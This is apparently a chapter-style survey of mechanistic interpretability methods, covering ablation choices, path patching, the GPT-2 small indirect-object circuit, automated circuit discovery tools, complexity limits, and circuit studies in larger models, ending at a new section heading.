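Researchers often want to know what happens when a component contributes nothing, rather than compare two specific prompts. But an activation has no neutral value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several replacements, including zero, the average over a chosen set of prompts (mean ablation) and the value on another prompt drawn at random (resampling ablation).

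Setting an activation to zero can move it far from anything the model normally produces. Later components may also rely on the component's average output as a constant, so removing that average can cause damage unrelated to the behaviour under study. Mean ablation keeps the average and removes what varies across the chosen prompts. If a head writes a different name for each prompt, mean ablation removes the particular name but may preserve the information that some name is coming.

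The information removed by replacing an activation with a mean therefore depends on which prompts are averaged. Every sentence like the one about John and Mary repeats the giver's name, so an average over such sentences would keep the signal that a name has been repeated. Replacing activations with that average would be a poor way to test whether the model needs the signal.

Resampling inserts a value that the component produces on another real prompt, but this value also carries information from that prompt, such as a different name, which can push the model towards another answer. Researchers therefore usually average over many samples. Mueller and colleagues describe resampling as mean ablation with a sample of one.

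They also note a trade-off between zero or mean ablation and patching with a matched pair of prompts. Patching with a matched pair is precise, but it misses components that matter for the task and have the same activations on both prompts. Zero and mean ablation find more of the relevant components, but also some incidental ones. In a test of subject-verb agreement, for example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make "is" less likely after "dog", even though the neuron has no general role in grammar.

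### Following one connection at a time

If replacing the output of head A changes the answer, A may have affected the logits directly, or a later head B may have used A's output. Ordinary patching can't separate these cases because everything after A changes with it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate them, by restricting activation patching to chosen connections between components.

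To test the connection from one head, the sender, to a later component, the receiver, they need an original prompt and a new one:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from the new prompt and every other head held at its original output. Recompute the MLP blocks and normalisation as usual.
3. Record what the receiver gets in this run. This may be its query, key or value input, or the final residual stream if the receiver is the logits.
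4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure the logit difference.

The second step holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so "direct" here means that the route passes through no other head.

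Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. A researcher states which paths matter, feeds all the others activations from a different input, and measures how much the output changes. They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. A score of 0% is no better than claiming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% matches the model's prediction error on every example. The minimal account, with one previous-token head and one induction step, scored only 28.2%. Also allowing certain paths through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%. An account can therefore identify a real mechanism but miss much of what the same heads do on ordinary text.

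### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Wang and colleagues combined these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

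They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names, with the two names in either order at the start. Over 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to words that were neither name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% accuracy for the same model on this task. The 99.3% and 80% figures are compatible if the lower one counts every top prediction other than the right name as a mistake.

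Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Typical attention in the example | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "Mary" | Record at "went" that "Mary" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "Mary" to the first | Signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
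| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "Mary" to "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the final "to" to the second "Mary" | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "Mary" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the final "to" to "John" | Raise the logit of "John" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the final "to" to "John" | Lower the logit of "John" |
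| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

The researchers traced the model's computation backwards, starting with the heads that affect the logits and then looking for the heads that affect those. For path patching, they paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, so that no name repeated, and averaged the results over more than 200 pairs.

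**Detecting the repeated name.** When the model reaches the second "Mary", two Duplicate Token Heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "Mary". Wang and colleagues found them by path patching from heads at this position to the values of the S-Inhibition Heads. To check whether the heads detect repetition in general, they ran the model on sequences of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly to a token's previous occurrence. A third Duplicate Token Head, 0.10, failed this test. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when a name is repeated it attends to the earlier occurrence.

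The same path-patching experiment identified heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to "went", the word after the first "Mary", as induction heads do. If they are induction heads, each should depend on a head that records the previous token. Path patching to their keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model on random sequences. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also passed the usual tests for induction heads by attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the logit of the token they attended to.

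Wang and colleagues propose that the output of these induction heads indicates where the first "Mary" was, as the output of the Duplicate Token Heads does. Induction heads are better known for copying the next token, but here that would mean predicting "went", which doesn't help in choosing between John and Mary.

The four S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the subject of the sentence (the "S"), which here is "Mary". At the final "to", they give about half of their attention, 0.51 on average, to the second "Mary". Path patching showed that they affect the Name Movers' queries, which determine where the Name Movers attend. When the researchers replaced the S-Inhibition signal on this route, the Name Movers attended more to the first "Mary" and less to "John".

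The signal could identify what to avoid by name (Mary) or by position (where "Mary" first appears). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserted them into runs on the original ones. One altered version of the example is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Mary is still the repeated name, but her first mention is now where the original has "John". When inserted into the original run, the name signal is therefore still correct, but the position signal points to "John". Over the dataset, this patch changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the repeated name now had the higher logit on average.

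When they used sentences with random names in the original arrangement, which kept the position signal but not the name signal, the logit difference only fell to 2.45. Reversing both signals gave −3.16, almost the exact opposite of the normal result. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

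The position and name terms are each 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name term is 0 for a random name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal seems to encode relative position, because adding text before the sentence without changing the distance between the two mentions of the subject left the logit difference unchanged.

The team also tested how detection connects to suppression by altering the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads instead. When they reversed the position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-Inhibition Heads directly. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the drop was less than 8% as large. The earlier heads therefore supply the position signal and very little of the name signal.

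Three Name Mover heads copy the right name, attending to it from the final "to" with an average attention weight of 0.59. Path patching from each of them to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference, which is evidence that they affect the prediction directly. The more one of these heads attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

To test copying outside these attention patterns, the researchers took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP block, multiplied it by a head's output-value matrix and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For each of the three heads, the name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

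Two Negative Name Movers attend to the same name and lower its logit. When Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign of the matrix reversed, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculate that these heads reduce the model's loss when it's wrong by making it less confident, but did not test this.

Patching one head at a time would have missed much of this circuit. When Zhang and Nanda tried this on matched prompts and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Movers. All the heads they detected were in the published circuit. They concluded that finding the rest of the circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

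### Testing the circuit as a whole

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three criteria, because evidence for each link does not establish that the 26 heads are enough or that all of them are needed. They counted each head at each position as a separate node, and the circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes. They removed nodes by mean ablation, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names. They averaged within each template to preserve the grammatical role of the word at each position.

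Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and F for the average logit difference that either one produces. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the whole model, which they measured as the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46. Since the whole model's logit difference is 3.56, the circuit retained 87% of it.

This percentage depends on how the researchers switched off the rest of the model. They left all the MLP blocks running, so the 26 heads did not produce the result by themselves. They also described the circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole nodes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that choices like this one strongly affect the circuit's score. Khadka (2026) still uses the task as a test case, but replaces every connection outside a circuit with its value from a corrupted prompt and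 compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, rather than two logits. Scores from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly.

Faithfulness also can't detect a missing duplicate. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for the same task and either is sufficient. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness addresses this by removing the same set of nodes K from both the circuit and the model and comparing what is left:

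|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This gap should be small for every subset K of the circuit. Suppose the model has two circuits for the same task and the researcher found only one. If K is that entire circuit, removing it leaves nothing in the explanation, but the model can still do the task with the other circuit.

There are far too many possible sets to check, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a program built node by node to make the gap large. The circuit did well on the random sets and the classes, but the program found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets combined two Name Movers, two Induction Heads and a Previous Token Head. Because the sets mixed several classes, it was hard to tell from them what the explanation was missing.

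The third criterion, minimality, requires every node v to make a difference, at least after some other nodes have gone:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

For each node, the researchers looked for a set K that made this change large. For example, with the other three S-Inhibition Heads removed, taking out head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every node passed, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference, and some Backup Name Movers barely exceeded it. With most of the other heads that affect the logits removed, taking out head 11.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

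A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why they wanted more than faithfulness. They left out all the backup and negative heads and the less clear-cut Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, leaving 13 of the 26 heads. The gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit, so the simpler circuit would look better by faithfulness alone. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness with random sets and whole classes of heads, though the program found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

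The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model detects repetition in order to discard a name, mentioning the right name twice should make it choose the wrong one more often. Adding a sentence such as "John had a good day" before Mary gives the drink raised how often the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra mention of the giver did not raise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and the test doesn't show whether the explanation holds for other reworded prompts.

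### Roles for heads, but no account of the weights

The result explains how one model handles one sentence pattern, in terms of attention heads and their roles. It identifies which heads move information, between which positions, and roughly what that information is. Unlike the analysis of modular addition, it does not derive most of the computation from the weights. The researchers used the Name Movers' output-value matrices to test for copying, but did not do the corresponding work for the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. They say they ran out of time and list the missing checks, which include whether the Duplicate Token Heads' query-key matrices match identical tokens and whether their output-value matrices copy positions.

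The circuit's largest omission is the MLP blocks, which the model needs. Removing only the first block reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the later blocks had little effect, but removing all of them together brought the difference down to −1.1. Some of the blocks may transform the signals that pass between heads, or supply information that any text would require.

Several steps in the attention heads also remain unexplained. At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary". Wang and colleagues found some heads that affect the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, but they can't fully explain this attention pattern. They also don't know how the Induction Heads encode the position of the first "Mary", or exactly what form that position signal takes.

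The heads are named for their part in this task, and the names may not cover everything they do. Most of the Name Movers and their backups also help to predict the next token in repeated random sequences, which contain no sentences about people. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of any behaviour because a component can act differently on other inputs. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, also found that only a few heads directly affected the logits. Some of them did not attend to either name, so the Name Mover explanation did not carry over unchanged.

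## Automatic circuit search and results from larger models

Testing each of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections separately by activation patching takes one forward pass (a complete run of the model) per connection and prompt. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Counted the same way, it has about 40 million connections, and each forward pass takes more computation. Researchers have tried to automate the search and to replace the individual tests with estimates that take less computation.

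### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole model and removes the connections that a behaviour does not seem to need. The researcher supplies clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts, a metric and a threshold τ. The usual metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when they are identical. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the program works backwards from the output:

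1. Take a component and one of its incoming connections. Replace the value on that connection with its value from the corrupted run.
2. Run the model and measure how much the output changes.
3. If the change is smaller than τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the component's other incoming connections, then move to the next component back, until the program reaches the input.

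Suppose, with invented numbers, that τ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050. The search removes a connection if corrupting it raises the divergence to 0.053, but keeps it if the divergence rises to 0.120. Working backwards saves effort because a component's inputs no longer matter once nothing reads from it.

The search is greedy and never reconsiders a removal. If either of two connections is enough for the behaviour, the program removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, which is now necessary. The resulting circuit works but doesn't show the redundancy, and testing the connections in a different order would have produced a different circuit. Thousands of removals can also add up to a large change, even if the effect of each is just below the threshold.

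Conmy and colleagues claimed that ACDC recovers most of a circuit that people had found by hand, and that it fully recovers the circuits of toy models when it replaces activations with zeros. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* makes a stronger claim, that ACDC automatically rediscovered the complete circuits for indirect object identification and for "greater-than", a task in which GPT-2 small must give a later end year for a war that began in 1812. The original, weaker claim is safer, and Conmy and colleagues themselves spoke of automating part of interpretability work.

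### Estimating a patch from its gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of every patch at once. A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. If the metric responded in a straight line, multiplying this rate by the full size of the change would give the effect of the patch:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the metric

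The gradient comes from the corrupted run, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. If an activation is 2 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimate is (5 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.3.

The method needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the gradients for all activations at once and takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Nanda considers GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, while the method takes the equivalent of about four, a speed-up of around 30,000 times. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and look closely only at those that matter.

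The estimates are also additive, so an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. A variant called edge attribution patching scores connections between components. It multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input, and it scores every connection from the same few passes.

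On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates matched the effects of real patches well for the heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most MLP blocks, but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP block. A linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one. The first MLP block seems to act as an extension of the embedding in this model, so its output probably jumps between tokens instead of varying smoothly.

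In a real patch, backup heads may compensate so well that the output hardly changes, while the linear estimate can still flag the heads involved. Nanda regards this as an advantage because he recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses. A missed component is worse than a false alarm for this purpose, because the researcher can check the highest-scoring components with real patches but will probably never look at the others.

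A gradient at a single point can miss a component completely. Suppose the metric stays at zero until an activation passes 4 and then rises by one for each further unit. Moving the activation from 0 to 10 raises the metric by 6. At 0 the gradient is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient at several points along the way:

estimated effect = (clean − corrupted) · average gradient between corrupted and clean

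In this example, the gradients at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, and 10 × 0.6 gives the correct answer of 6. Combining this averaging with edge attribution gives EAP-IG, which needs more passes than the single-point version, but the number of passes still doesn't depend on how many connections the model has. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) chose EAP-IG for *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* because it yields more faithful circuits with fewer connections than plain edge attribution. They describe methods that actually patch each connection as more accurate but too slow for their purpose.

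To turn a list of scores into a circuit, Tigges and colleagues added connections in order of absolute score and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

### How the search methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), compares such methods on the same models and tasks. Its faithfulness score uses the same scale as the effect of a patch, with 0 for a circuit that performs no better than the fully corrupted model and 1 for one that performs as well as the full model. Because the score of a single circuit depends on the size the researcher chose, the benchmark scores circuits containing larger and larger fractions of the highest-ranked components and takes the area under the resulting curve. Attribution methods and mask optimisation did better than the other methods by this measure. Mask optimisation attaches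 an adjustable gate to every connection and uses gradient descent to close as many gates as possible while preserving the output.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on the benchmark, teams did particularly well by combining several methods or by filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. The benefit of combining methods suggests that a single run of one method is a noisy guide to which components matter. The rankings also depend on the faithfulness score being reliable, which later experiments give reason to doubt.

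Khadka compared ACDC and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with a third method, MechRL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program to prune circuits. The table gives the number of connections in the smallest circuit found with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit makes the same predictions as the full model, and 0 matches the result of cutting every connection.

| Behaviour | ACDC (forward passes) | EAP-IG | MechRL |
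|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 |
| Indirect object identification | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Next argument in a Python docstring | 502 (19,940) | 2,000 | 725, at 0.89 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached; 0.72 with 113 (5,171) | Not reached with 3,000 | 650, at 0.89 |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, but it needed thousands of passes for each. EAP-IG needs very little compute by comparison and does equally well on greater-than, where a few connections account for most of the effect. It does badly on syllogisms and capitals, where the computation is more spread out. Ranking by KL divergence instead of each task's own metric changed which behaviours failed but did not remove the failures. Khadka attributes the failures to the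 scores, which correlate only weakly with the true effect of corrupting a connection. For "The capital of France is", ACDC did not find a circuit with a faithfulness above 0.72 at any of the three thresholds tried.

MechRL addresses a different problem, the need to start a new search for each behaviour. Khadka trained one pruning program on twelve behaviours (four variants each of three tasks) and then applied it to seven new ones without further training. Its circuits for the new behaviours had faithfulness scores from 0.826 to 0.997 and contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had identified, for example 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. They were usually more faithful than circuits of the same size made of the highest-scoring connections, so the program had learned to do more than pick the connections with the top scores.

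It is less clear how much computation the method saves. Using the trained program once takes about 2,500 passes, but training it took about 600,000. The table's figures for syllogisms and capitals also required extra training of roughly 40,000 passes per behaviour, which is more than ACDC uses. Khadka acknowledges that the method neither uses the least computation nor finds the smallest circuits, and presents it as evidence that a program can learn to search.

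It can't search the whole model either. EAP-IG first narrows the 32,000 connections to 3,000, and the search can't recover any that were discarded. Khadka left out induction for this reason. A faithful induction circuit became possible only with about 16,000 candidate connections, half of those in the model. This is sobering because induction is one of the best-understood mechanisms in Transformers, and its minimal form can be described in four steps.

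CircuitLasso does without interventions altogether. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record activations on many ordinary inputs and try to predict each component from a weighted sum of earlier ones. Writing X for the recorded activations and A for the weights, the program minimises

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises every non-zero weight, so most weights fall to exactly zero. Each remaining weight counts as a connection from component i to component j. Weights from later components to earlier ones are fixed at zero, because later components can't influence earlier ones.

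On 17 tasks in small Transformers whose true circuits are known, CircuitLasso found circuits that differed from the true ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for edge attribution without integrated gradients. Four fifths of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections. It took 16 seconds per task, compared with 49 for EAP-IG and 34 for the version without integrated gradients.

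The speed matters most for sparse autoencoder features, which are far more numerous than heads. But a regression on recorded activations finds correlations, which need not be causal. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to an earlier one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link a spurious correlation, probably due to sentences in which both occur. They describe the result as a "dependency skeleton" and warn against treating its weights as exact causal effects. Researchers still have to test the proposed connections by patching before making causal claims.

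### Why no method guarantees the smallest circuit

Each of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections can be in or out of a circuit, so there are more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits. The search could still be easy if a clever algorithm can avoid most of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study when such algorithms can exist.

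Finding the smallest circuit that preserves a network's answer is hard because it can require solving the set cover problem. Imagine a network with many detectors, each of which recognises some of the conditions for an answer. Ordinary neurons can be connected so that the output is right only if the remaining detectors together recognise every condition. The smallest circuit that preserves the answer is then the smallest group of detectors that covers all the conditions. This is the set cover problem, so a method that always found the smallest circuit quickly would also solve set cover quickly. Set cover is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

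This result concerns the worst case. Unless that widespread belief is wrong, no fast method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every possible network, and faster computers would only postpone the problem. The result doesn't show that trained language models contain the hard cases, since training may produce networks with much simpler structure than someone could build on purpose.

Some circuits are still easy to find. A program can keep deleting connections until no single further deletion is acceptable, which takes at most about n² tests for n connections. The resulting circuit may be larger than necessary. ACDC's circuit for the simple syllogism has 108 connections, far fewer than the 3,000 tried with EAP-IG, but nobody has shown that 108 is the minimum. Checking a proposed circuit is also easy if success is defined only on a fixed list of prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*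 (2026) pursues automatic discovery with provable guarantees, which would be most useful when a circuit has to work beyond such a list.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) was the first detailed test on a very large model, and it did not use an automatic search. The researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends just before the letter of the answer. The model has to work out which answer is correct and then name its label, and the researchers studied only the second step.

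That step required a large model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter 26% of the time, no better than guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version chose it 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when graded on the text of the answers instead. The smaller models also failed when the question only asked which option was identical to a given word.

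The researchers first calculated how much each component directly adds to the logit of the correct letter. A component's output reaches the logits through one division, for normalisation, and one matrix multiplication, so a single run is enough to calculate the direct effect of every component. They subtracted the average over the four letters, which removes anything that only helps the model to recognise a multiple-choice question. Out of 5,200 heads and MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Patching in the outputs of all 45 together from a prompt with a different correct letter recovered most of the model's loss and accuracy for that letter.

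The heads fell roughly into four groups. Some attended to the correct letter, some to all four letters about equally, and some mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer. The rest attended to the last few tokens and may amplify a signal that is already there. Lieberum and colleagues concentrated on the first group, which they call "correct letter" heads, and proposed the following mechanism:

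1. An earlier head attends from the final position to the text of the correct answer and brings information about it to the final position.
2. A correct letter head uses this information in its query.
3. The query matches the key at the correct label, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies the letter, which raises its logit.

The heads attended to the labels. This is evidence against another design the researchers had considered, in which the model first copies each label to the text of its answer and later reads it from there. A label comes before its answer in the prompt, so its position can't contain any information about that answer. The model must therefore have identified the answer elsewhere, or worked it out from the options that came earlier.

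To find out what the queries and keys represent, Lieberum and colleagues collected them from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages and looked for the few directions in which they varied most. The heads did as well with queries and keys limited to three of these directions as with the full vectors. In the head with the largest effect, the keys formed four clusters, one for each label, at the corners of a tetrahedron, and four equally distant points require three dimensions.

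The directions seem to represent a mixture of position in a list and the particular letters A to D. If they represented position alone, they should also work with other labels. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made little difference, but when the labels were random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The new queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but lay closer to the average, so they matched less strongly. With the labels 1 to 4, the model itself did badly and the heads attended very little to the numbers.

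The components were harder to explain than to find. The researchers wrote a few lines of pseudocode for the heads, with variable names such as "item_nums", but cautioned that the names were only approximately right. More accurate code would have to specify how strongly the heads respond to each kind of label, and at that level of detail they thought it better to keep the original matrices. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, or what the individual neurons in the 13 MLP blocks do.

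Chinchilla is now an old model, but few later studies have searched for circuits in models of its size. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most direct circuit discovery still uses models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Whether small models predict larger ones

If larger models used the same algorithms as small ones, researchers could do much of the work on small models. Tigges and colleagues tested whether they do using Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, with copies (checkpoints) saved at many points in training. They found circuits for four simple tasks in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Even with EAP-IG, analyzing so many checkpoints of the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, would have taken too much compute.

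The components behind these tasks appeared after similar amounts of training regardless of model size. Induction heads appeared after about two billion tokens, and Name Movers, the heads that copy the right name in indirect object identification, appeared after two to eight billion. The models became able to do the tasks at about the same time as the components appeared.

Individual heads changed roles during training, while performance stayed level. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a Name Mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, another head stopped continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", and a head in a later layer took over this role. To check whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers measured how much each stage of the indirect-object circuit depended on the stage before it. These dependencies remained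 mostly above 50% during training and across model sizes.

Some details differed. The smallest of these circuits lacked Duplicate Token Heads, which signal that a name has appeared before, but the larger ones had them. Heads that lower the logits of earlier names hurt performance slightly in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they suppressed the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

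An algorithm found in a small model is a good first guess for a larger model of the same family, but a list of the attention heads that carry it out may be out of date after further training. The tasks were easy enough for small models, and all but the weakest Pythia model ended up about equally good at them. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more than one solution, might give different results.

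Shao and colleagues tried to avoid searching the larger model by using its similarities to a smaller one. They trained a matrix to convert importance scores for the small model's heads and MLP blocks into scores for the large model's. From the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to the 3-billion one, the converted scores did well even on tasks left out of the training. They averaged 0.44 on the benchmark's measure over six tasks, compared with 0.38 for attribution on the larger model itself and 0.25 for a random conversion. Transfer was weaker across larger gaps in size and much weaker in the Qwen2.5 model family.

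The comparison is less impressive on some tasks because direct attribution did poorly. For addition, direct attribution scored 0.26, barely above random, while the converted score was 0.51. This is evidence that small models carry useful information, and also that a standard attribution method can do badly on a model with only 3 billion parameters.

### Attention design and the number of important heads

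*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that a model's attention design is a better predictor of how concentrated its circuits are than its size. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, and counted how many heads he had to remove to destroy 80% of the performance.

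| Model | Indirect object identification | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No measurable ability | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall column uses facts that every model in a family knows. These results suggest that the number of important heads does not simply rise with model size. The difference between families is small for indirect object identification and very large for factual recall.

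The difference may not be due to attention, because the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training method. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models trained with and without it. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia had to complete a sentence while Qwen2.5 had to answer a question.

Head counts are also not directly comparable between the Qwen models and Pythia. Removing "one head" in these Qwen models means removing a set of keys and values shared by six or seven query heads, which removes more computation than removing one head in Pythia. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it affects half of a layer's attention. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer for both indirect object identification and factual recall. A first-layer head may do something that the model needs for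 almost any text, in which case removing it would ruin both tasks without revealing a circuit for either. Venkatesh's controls, which remove heads in other layers, do not rule this out.

Some of the results also conflict. Venkatesh writes that factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B takes eight removals to break and describes the contrast with the larger models as a sudden transition, but the results table lists only one removal. Venkatesh also found no working induction in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its indirect-object circuit. Venkatesh's study is a good reason to compare model families as well as sizes, but it does not establish that grouped attention makes large models easier to interpret.

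### Arithmetic and the limits of a subgraph

Research on addition shows that a circuit can leave open which algorithm a model uses. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 had one algorithm, which researchers could write as a few trigonometric identities. There are two rather different accounts of how language models that learned arithmetic from text do it. Nikankin and colleagues describe a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each support some answers and together single out the right one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a trigonometric account, closer to the small network's use of rotations around circles.

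To compute 47 + 38 with a bag of heuristics, a model might use one neuron that favours answers in the eighties because both numbers fall within certain ranges, and another that favours answers ending in 5 because of the last digits. Neither neuron adds, but 85 is the only answer that both support. Such a model would need a great many of these rules, with gaps and overlaps among them, and a complete description might be little more than a list of them. In a trigonometric account, the same formula applies to every pair of numbers, so the description is short however many neurons carry it out.

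The accounts may be compatible, since a rule about last digits follows a cycle of length ten, which a circle represents naturally. A model could also use a formula for part of the calculation and separate rules for the rest.

A circuit search can't distinguish between the two accounts of how the model adds, because under either one, heads could bring the two numbers to the final position and MLP blocks there could produce the answer. The same components and connections would then pass the same faithfulness test. Shao and colleagues could predict which components are important for addition in a larger model without taking a position on how it adds.

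Programs such as ACDC and MechRL can save a researcher a lot of patching, but they return only a subgraph, and the researcher still has to work out what its parts compute. Lieberum and colleagues used existing methods to locate the important heads in a 70-billion-parameter model, but had to write new prompts to learn that "second item in a list" was only part of what those heads represent. For addition, researchers would also have to find numbers or interventions for which the two accounts predict different errors.

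## When interventions mislead

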